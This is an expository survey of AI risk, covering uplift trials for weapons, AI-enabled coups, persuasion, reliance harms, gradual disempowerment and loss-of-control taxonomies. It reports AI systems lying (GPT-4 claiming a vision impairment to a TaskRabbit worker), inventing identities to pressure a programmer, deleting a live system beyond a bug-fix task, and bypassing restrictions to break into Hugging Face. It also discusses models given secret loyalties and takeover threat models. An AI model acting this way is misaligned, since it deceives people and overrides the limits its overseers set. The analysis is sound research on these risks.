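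In a real laboratory, AI gave novices little help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. Both groups could use the internet. Participants worked alone, without instruction, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A co-author writing for METR (2026) said the result surprised many experts.

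So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less helpful by the end than in the second week.

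One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skill that nobody can pick up from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats skill rather than knowledge as the main barrier for an untrained person. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis of one task counted 56 people in the AI group as ready for the hands-on stage, of whom 12 succeeded, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues rechecked the notebooks and found that only 29 had made workable choices in the earlier stage, which needed no laboratory skill. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so a lack of laboratory skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

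This matters for forecasting because developers can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, though it is good evidence about those from mid-2025.

People with more training may gain more in absolute terms. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. The 12 who used the model wrote significantly better plans than the six who had only the internet, but none of the plans was complete. Graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail, and the plans written with the model contained 4.3 of them on average. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs, so the biologists added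 little. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often beat novices who used them.

Anthropic's later assessments suggest that uplift is increasing. The company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it fell short of the company's threshold for assistance with novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results for the next version. Graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These time estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

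Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start and another planned without it. A third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, which separated help in making a plan from help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every domain, the model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A test that scored only the instructions would have suggested uplift in the other three domains too.

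A single uplift figure also gives little information about who gains. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone attacker mainly gets information and help with problems, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. Insiders may get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in proportion because they start with so much, but a small improvement could matter more for them.

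Uplift also does not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if lack of motive, materials or time also prevents attacks.

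### Replacing the people a coup needs

AI can also help an attacker by supplying labour. Anyone who tries to seize a country by force needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation a small group would otherwise need.

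They describe three ways this could come about:

- A head of state or another leader deploys AI systems that are openly loyal to them, in place of soldiers and officials who might object.
- Someone with access to a system's training gives it a secret loyalty. The system passes its tests, an army or a ministry adopts it, and it later acts for whoever planted the loyalty.
- A few people in a company or a government gain exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else has, and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

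The fewer accomplices a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real accomplices do not decide independently, however. Soldiers, for example, watch one another, and one soldier's refusal or obedience can lead others to do the same.

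Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, sorts misuse by its outcome, such as war, totalitarianism or social decay. He rates a permanent totalitarian takeover as severe but not very plausible, partly because totalitarian states have been rare. He describes his ratings as intuitive first impressions. The historical argument is also weaker if Davidson and colleagues are right, since totalitarian states may have been rare partly because rulers have depended on so many people.

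A better objection is that the argument requires a good deal of automation first, because human soldiers can still refuse orders. AI systems could refuse too, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them not to help with coups, to audit them for secret loyalties, and to spread access to the strongest capabilities among several institutions. Training a model to refuse protects against ordinary customers but much less against the people who control the training, who are the most likely plotters in two of the three scenarios. Auditors therefore need to be independent of those people.

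### Persuasion and deception

People who mean no harm may still cause it because an AI system has changed what they believe. The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. It compared the views of people who had discussed an issue with a model with those of a control group. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect.

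The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers led this work, identifies two consequences in its report. First, small models with published parameters could rival much larger ones after training for persuasion, so the ability will not stay with a few companies. Second, the most effective instruction, which was to fill the conversation with checkable facts, also made the models' claims less accurate. A company that rewarded a sales assistant for changing customers' minds might therefore unintentionally get one that misinforms them, the same problem as with rewarding an agent for closed tickets.

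*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real elections. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118, voters who opposed the model's candidate shifted by around 10 points.

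People whose views shift on a rating scale straight after a conversation may not act differently. A voter who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still prefers the other candidate. The participants had also agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, which few voters would give a campaign's chatbot. In real life, voters would also hear from the other side, friends and newspapers. Opinions drift back as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, though that is a good deal for one short conversation.

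Ordinary use looks less worrying so far. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, people who looked up political issues with AI ended up with almost the same beliefs, true and false, as people who used a search engine. But those models were answering questions and had no instruction to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about a model that a campaign has trained to win votes.

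Deception needs a much smaller change of mind, because a single mistaken click may be enough. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent fraudulent emails to 101 volunteers. AI-written emails based on automated research into each person got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as emails written by human experts, while generic junk mail got 12%. In the same year, news broke that an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong had paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate his colleagues. That case belongs in two rows of the opening table, since the fraudsters wanted the harm and the employee did not.

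An AI system may also deceive someone without anyone telling it to. In the AI Security Institute's July test, the agent invented identities to pressure a programmer to approve malicious code. The programmer refused, which shows that the person an agent relies on can stop the harm, but an agent that can easily contact thousands of people needs only one of them to agree.

### Agents that hire people

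An AI system can pay people to act for it instead of persuading them. The best-known case comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Evaluators from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, were examining whether the model could gain resources, and it needed someone to solve a visual puzzle of the kind websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

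Although the model came up with the lie itself, a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, which the model could not do. People often leave out the researcher's part and tell this story as if the model had acted alone.

Agents now need less of that help. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people and pay them to run errands, attend meetings or take photographs. The Wired reporter Reece Rogers signed up and found that much of the work was publicity for AI companies. These documented cases show that agents can hire people, but none involved anything close to serious harm.

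The threat model is still plausible, because an agent could hire people to do what it can't easily do itself. In the RepliBench tests, models had trouble passing identity checks, which a worker with a passport could pass for them. A worker can also do physical tasks, such as signing for a parcel. An agent could divide a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, so that no participant would recognise the whole. Training workers to be suspicious would therefore help little. A supplier or a bank has a better chance of noticing, because it may see several of the pieces and can ask who the customer is.

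A hired worker may fully understand what they are doing. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI system recruits a criminal to steal its parameters, which makes the criminal both an employee and an attacker. The right safeguard depends on whether the worker would stop if told the truth.

### People who rely on AI

AI can harm people even when nobody is using it against anyone. The water company's technician, for example, reasonably trusted a ticket that was falsely marked "closed", and that single false report caused the harm. Other harms build up slowly, as people lose a skill or come to depend on the system for company.

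The clearest sign of lost skill comes from doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it will do the most harm when the software fails or a doctor moves to a clinic without it.

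A randomised experiment on learning avoids that weakness. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss, so the product's design mattered at least as much as the students' self-control.

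Emotional reliance is harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. It also followed an online community for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many posters described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep. They were describing their own symptoms and were keen enough to join such a community, so their experience is a poor guide to that of most users.

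Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, but not how long people spent on it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but lonely people may also use chatbots more.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

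In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety researchers neglect these harms. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive or mental health. The search would have missed some relevant work that uses other terms, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. They suggest several reasons for the neglect. For example, dependence develops over many conversations, so testers can't spot it in a single answer as they can violent text. Companies also have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, so Chalkidis and Søgaard want regulation as well as technical changes.

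Classifying threats by intent may add to the neglect of these harms, because nobody wants them and the system may be working as its developer designed it to.

### When a user and a model encourage each other

Whether a person is an attacker with AI help or someone led astray by AI depends on where the harmful aim came from. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A London court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his aim wise. The court jailed him for nine years in 2023.

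Chail's case only partly resembles misuse. He brought the plan to the conversation, but DeepMind defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm, and he was seeking approval rather than instructions. The chatbot gave him no technical uplift, though it may have strengthened his resolve, which none of the biology trials measure. He was also psychotic by the time of the break-in, which makes it even harder to treat his intention as fixed before the conversation.

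*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work as a loop. A user voices an unusual belief, a chatbot trained to be agreeable supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. A simple invented model shows why it is hard to name one source. Suppose the user starts with one unit of conviction. The chatbot returns m units of encouragement for each unit the user expresses, and each unit of encouragement adds u units to the user's conviction. The total is then:

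1 + mu + (mu)² + … = 1 / (1 − mu), as long as mu is less than 1

| Chatbot's agreeableness (m) | User's susceptibility (u) | Final conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Because m and u multiply, the growth can't be divided into one part due to the user and another due to the chatbot. Halving m has the same effect as halving u. The first two rows also show how a chatbot can seem harmless when a company tests it on typical users but still be dangerous for a few users.

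Asking who could have changed the outcome is more useful than asking who was the source of the harm. A developer can reduce m for every user at once by training the chatbot to disagree, raise doubts or direct someone to help. Nobody can reduce u for every user at once, though a friend or doctor may reduce it for one person. This does not excuse a user who meant to do harm, since a court can hold that user responsible while an engineer fixes the chatbot.

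The choice of label matters in court. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in part that he had misused the product by breaking its terms of use. This fits ISO/IEC's product-safety definition of "misuse", which requires no intent to harm. Under that definition, however, suppliers are still responsible for allowing for how children can be expected to behave.

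## Sudden and gradual loss of control

Harm from AI can be gradual, as when a doctor who relies on it loses a skill over months, or sudden, as when an agent breaks into a network overnight. Several classifications sort accounts of AI catastrophe by how the harm unfolds over time. Most of these accounts concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive.

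### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The standard example is Bostrom's imagined system that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

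Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake text and video have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

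In the accumulative hypothesis, the weakening is gradual but the collapse that follows is fast. It differs from the decisive hypothesis more in the number of causes than in the speed of collapse. One system affects everything in the decisive case, while in the accumulative case many systems each damage a particular sector and the damage combines. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of the most advanced AI to address decisive risk, and a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do, to address accumulative risk.

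One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and countries also use their connections to share vaccines and aid.

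*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains more fully why the harms might compound. It claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to make things much worse than each would alone, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an agent with insatiable goals. The model therefore doesn't rely on most of the conditions that the decisive hypothesis requires.

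The main mechanism is that some harms make a society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, repeated attacks can exhaust hospitals and ministries, and disinformation can keep people from agreeing on what is wrong. Rich people may be able to protect themselves and so feel little pressure to act.

A simple invented model shows how sharp the effect can be. A government can handle ten crises a year, and each one it fails to handle reduces the next year's capacity by one. Its capacity holds steady at ten crises a year, but with eleven it falls to nine, then seven, then three, and is gone in the fifth year. If the government also rebuilds one unit of capacity each year, it can face eleven crises a year indefinitely.

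The dispute is largely about that rebuilding. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out people who notice the damage and organise against it. Bales grants that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he is making only the modest and reasonable claim that the threat deserves study.

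### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system works against oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to systems too fast or opaque to check, or they stop checking because they trust the results.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes and acquires resources. In the second, which the paper calls institutional compromise, a legitimately deployed agent goes beyond what its organisation intended. The paper's example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which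 caused a 13-hour outage.

Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the first threat model needed abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated, while the second needed nothing new. In July, OpenAI's agents bypassed the company's restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. The agents did not try to take power, but the incident makes active loss look less remote than it did in June.

Passive loss of control can happen without any incident. According to Bollinger and colleagues, people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done, and unintentionally transfer authority to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but that result depends on users'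 scepticism, which months of good advice will reduce.

Relying on advice is not harmful in itself, as when a patient follows the advice of a good surgeon. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, holds that deference disempowers someone only if it has certain effects, such as distorting their view of reality or leading them to judgements that are not really their own.

People may also keep the formal power to stop a system after losing the practical ability to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can retain the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. The water company's manager might be allowed to switch off the maintenance agent but decide against it, because nobody on the night shift remembers how to restart a pump.

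### Three degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), classifies events by severity and persistence, regardless of how fast they happen. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set off.

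| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it made the purchase without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain but perhaps at great cost | In a published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
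| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible damage, which nobody can ever contain | A nuclear winter ruins farming, and humanity never recovers |

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. None fell below $1.4 billion, a figure based on a threshold that the US government has used for events of national importance. They conclude that researchers do not normally use "loss of control" to mean deviations. A literal reading of the European Code's definition could cover Operator's purchase, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading because the Code concerns large-scale risks.

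They convert each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62 even though the cost at 100, which represents extinction, is about 390,000 times as high. A score of 50 corresponds to about $23 million.

A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent, but their graph cannot show the difference. A one-day blackout that costs $10 billion gets the same two scores as a $10 billion harm that nobody knows how to stop. Gradual loss of control would be hardest to place on the graph, because it might become very difficult to reverse before it had cost much. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain, but they warn that loss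 of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system setting out to take it. Their six claims reduce to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
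2. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, and people have less power to influence them.
3. Competition rewards the institutions that make this change, and AI will pursue incentives that are already bad for people more effectively than people do.

Influence in one institution can help gain influence in another, so losses of human influence reinforce each other until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

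For the first premise, they point to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a strong democracy, but it built its democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it still depends on Norwegians to staff its army, courts and oil platforms. A government that could replace all these workers would depend on its citizens less than any oil state ever has.

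Another objection is that rich societies already look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. Laws, affection and a sense of fairness clearly matter as well as need. But pensioners vote and their children work, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered. The premise is only that institutions serve people partly because they need them. That is hard to deny, but nobody knows how large a part need plays.

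Economists' standard objection to the second premise is that even if AI did everything better than people, people could still specialise in whatever they were least bad at and trade it. Bales also notes that automation can create new jobs and raise demand for the tasks that remain. But trade guarantees people only some income, which may be less than they need to live on.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts this reply into a mathematical form. An AI's self-interest is enough to protect people only while

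dependence on people + cost of conflict > the share people need

In an invented example, people need 10% of the economy. An AI that took this share would lose 15% of the economy by going without their work and another 5% in the conflict. It does better by leaving them their share, because it would lose 20% to gain 10%. If automation reduces the loss from going without their work to 3%, the total loss falls to 8%, and the AI's self-interest no longer protects people.

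Critics can answer that AI may make the economy so large that people need only a tiny share of it. If they need 1%, an 8% share is ample. This is a strong point, but the cost of conflict may also shrink as a proportion of a much larger economy. The AI might leave people alone, though it would have a reason not to if it wanted the land or energy they use. Critics also point to very unequal partners in biology that have lived together for a long time, such as people and farm animals, although people would be in the position of the farm animals.

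The third premise is easiest to see in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that a country that fails to adopt a superior AI system may seem irresponsible. As AI takes on more military decisions, operations become too complex for people to supervise meaningfully, even if nobody wants that result. In civilian work, the first step may be smaller, because *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone.

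But rivals can sometimes agree to limit competition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might, out of self-interest, insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, because a human officer may disobey a disastrous order. Jedlička adds that AI will not spread uniformly. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of its economy, so disempowerment might go far in one place and stall in another.

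Jedlička also thinks that people will resist. Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers in the Swing Riots destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. He says Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt only in passing, by assuming that security forces equipped with AI will prevent it.

Jedlička is right that this is a gap, but his examples only partly support his case, since he grants that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If the second premise is true, resistance weakens the longer people wait, so the possibility of resistance is a better reason to expect early conflict than to expect a good outcome later.

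Another objection is that institutions can correct each other, as when a government taxes or regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence also flows the other way. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to give them the laws they want.

Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent any of this. *Human-AI Mutualism* notes that the problem would then move from the machines to the people who control them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It also summarises three kinds of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The last could happen while everyone lived comfortably, and people disagree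 about whether that would be a catastrophe.

### Accidents that no single system causes

Harm can also come from several systems that each work as designed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the classic account of this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

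Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. He argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity. Critics point out that constant training has prevented most of the accidents one might expect in air traffic control and on aircraft carriers, so a serious accident may take a very long time to happen.

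The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had both properties. According to US regulators' report, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and prices fell further. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover.

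A pause in trading worked because it loosened the coupling, and nobody had to understand the crash first. The case also shows that the label "accident" can be incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Researchers doubt that he was the main cause, but the crash involved some misuse even though it had looked like a pure accident of interaction.

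AI agents add new kinds of interaction because they can read one another's messages and copy one another's behaviour, as happened when cheating spread through Vaid's networks. In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined what accounts focused on a single model leave out. It drew on public information from real companies and laws to analyse a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software.

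Most frameworks for loss of control concentrate on a model's misalignment, such as deception. The analysis found problems in the organisation around the model:

- Nobody named is responsible. The public documents assign no one to four tasks, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict a system.
- Expansion is easier than retreat. They name someone who can widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but no counterpart who can narrow it.
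- Small changes add up. Reviewers check each change to the code separately, so nobody checks whether a hundred acceptable changes have together weakened security.
- Alerts come late. If monitoring takes 30 minutes and an agent makes one change a minute, it can make 30 changes before anyone hears of the first.

Common engineering methods can miss such problems too. A fault tree traces an accident to the failure of particular parts, and some related methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Probabilities are also hard to estimate, because no catastrophic case has ever occurred.

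These findings concern public documents, so a company may have filled the gaps privately. According to the analysis, other analysts would probably identify different hazards. OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff had seen before the July incident gives the findings some independent support, and a better test of the model would not have fixed that failure.

### Two risks or two speeds?

Speed and cause are separate axes, because active and passive loss can each happen quickly or slowly.

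| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An agent escapes and disables the systems that could stop it | People hand a market or power grid to programs that bring it down in minutes |
| Gradual | A system behaves well for years while it gains influence | Institutions slowly stop needing people |

Writers usually discuss only the upper left and lower right cells, which makes "sudden" sound like another word for hostile AI. The lower left cell is the hardest to recognise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent with no competitors and the correct goal of promoting human welfare could still find it rational to leave people with only formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition among many systems could lead to the same outcome. *The Veto Variable* concludes that this outcome deserves more concern than any particular route to it. But the route matters a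 lot when choosing safeguards, because retraining one agent does nothing about competition between companies.

Bales argues that a takeover is more plausible in a society that gradual harms have already weakened. AI systems in such a society may already hold a lot of power, so they need less ability to seize the rest, and people are less able to agree on a response. An estimate of takeover risk based on today's institutions could therefore be too low for later, weaker ones. Gradual and sudden loss of control seem best understood as different causes that can lead to the same result and make each other more likely.

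One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine replacing every AI system with one that does exactly what its operator wants. If people would then keep their influence, the cause is misalignment, but if they would still lose it, the cause lies in the institutions. A practical version is to take a decision back from the AI system, as the water company could do by running its pumps without the agent for a weekend. If the agent tried to keep its access, that would be evidence of active loss. If it stopped when told and the staff could not manage without it, the loss would be passive.

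The two causes also leave different traces. Bollinger and colleagues would check for unexpected network connections and copies to detect an escaped agent, and would check purchasing records and budgets to detect institutional compromise. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track measures such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from human labour and ordinary capital.

Evidence about resilience is much more useful for testing the gradual hypothesis than the sudden one. If harms are accumulating as Kasirzadeh describes, societies should take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size. A decade of quick recoveries would count against gradual accumulation, but it would be almost no evidence about a sudden takeover, which could happen in a society that had shown no earlier decline.

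## The categories that laws and company policies use

Laws and company policies can require someone to act on a particular category of risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

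### From a category to a decision

The Code has two lists of risks. Appendix 1.1 contains the five broad types, from public health to society as a whole, which developers use to search for candidates. The European Commission adds examples as varied as major accidents, public mental health, non-human welfare and concentration of power. A candidate counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Appendix 1.4 contains four risks that signatories must always assess:

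- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon easier to build.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

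Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at hacking. Cyber offence is on the second list, so the developer cannot drop it at the identification stage and has to write scenarios, such as a small criminal gang using the model to break into a water utility and stop the pumps. The developer then gathers evidence about past attacks, tests the model, works out the steps that lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can use numbers or words such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

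Next, the developer compares the results with its own risk tiers. For the four mandatory risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public resources do, or helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3 closely matches the "Critical" rating that OpenAI uses elsewhere for models that can attack hardened systems in new ways without human help. If the model could carry out the gang's whole attack on a reasonably well-defended utility, it would be in Tier 2 or above.

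A developer can still release a model that reaches a tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable after adding safeguards, such as filters or limiting access to vetted users. The Commission sets the four categories, but each developer proposes how much risk is acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the process, starting with identifying the risks. If the risk is acceptable, the developer sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

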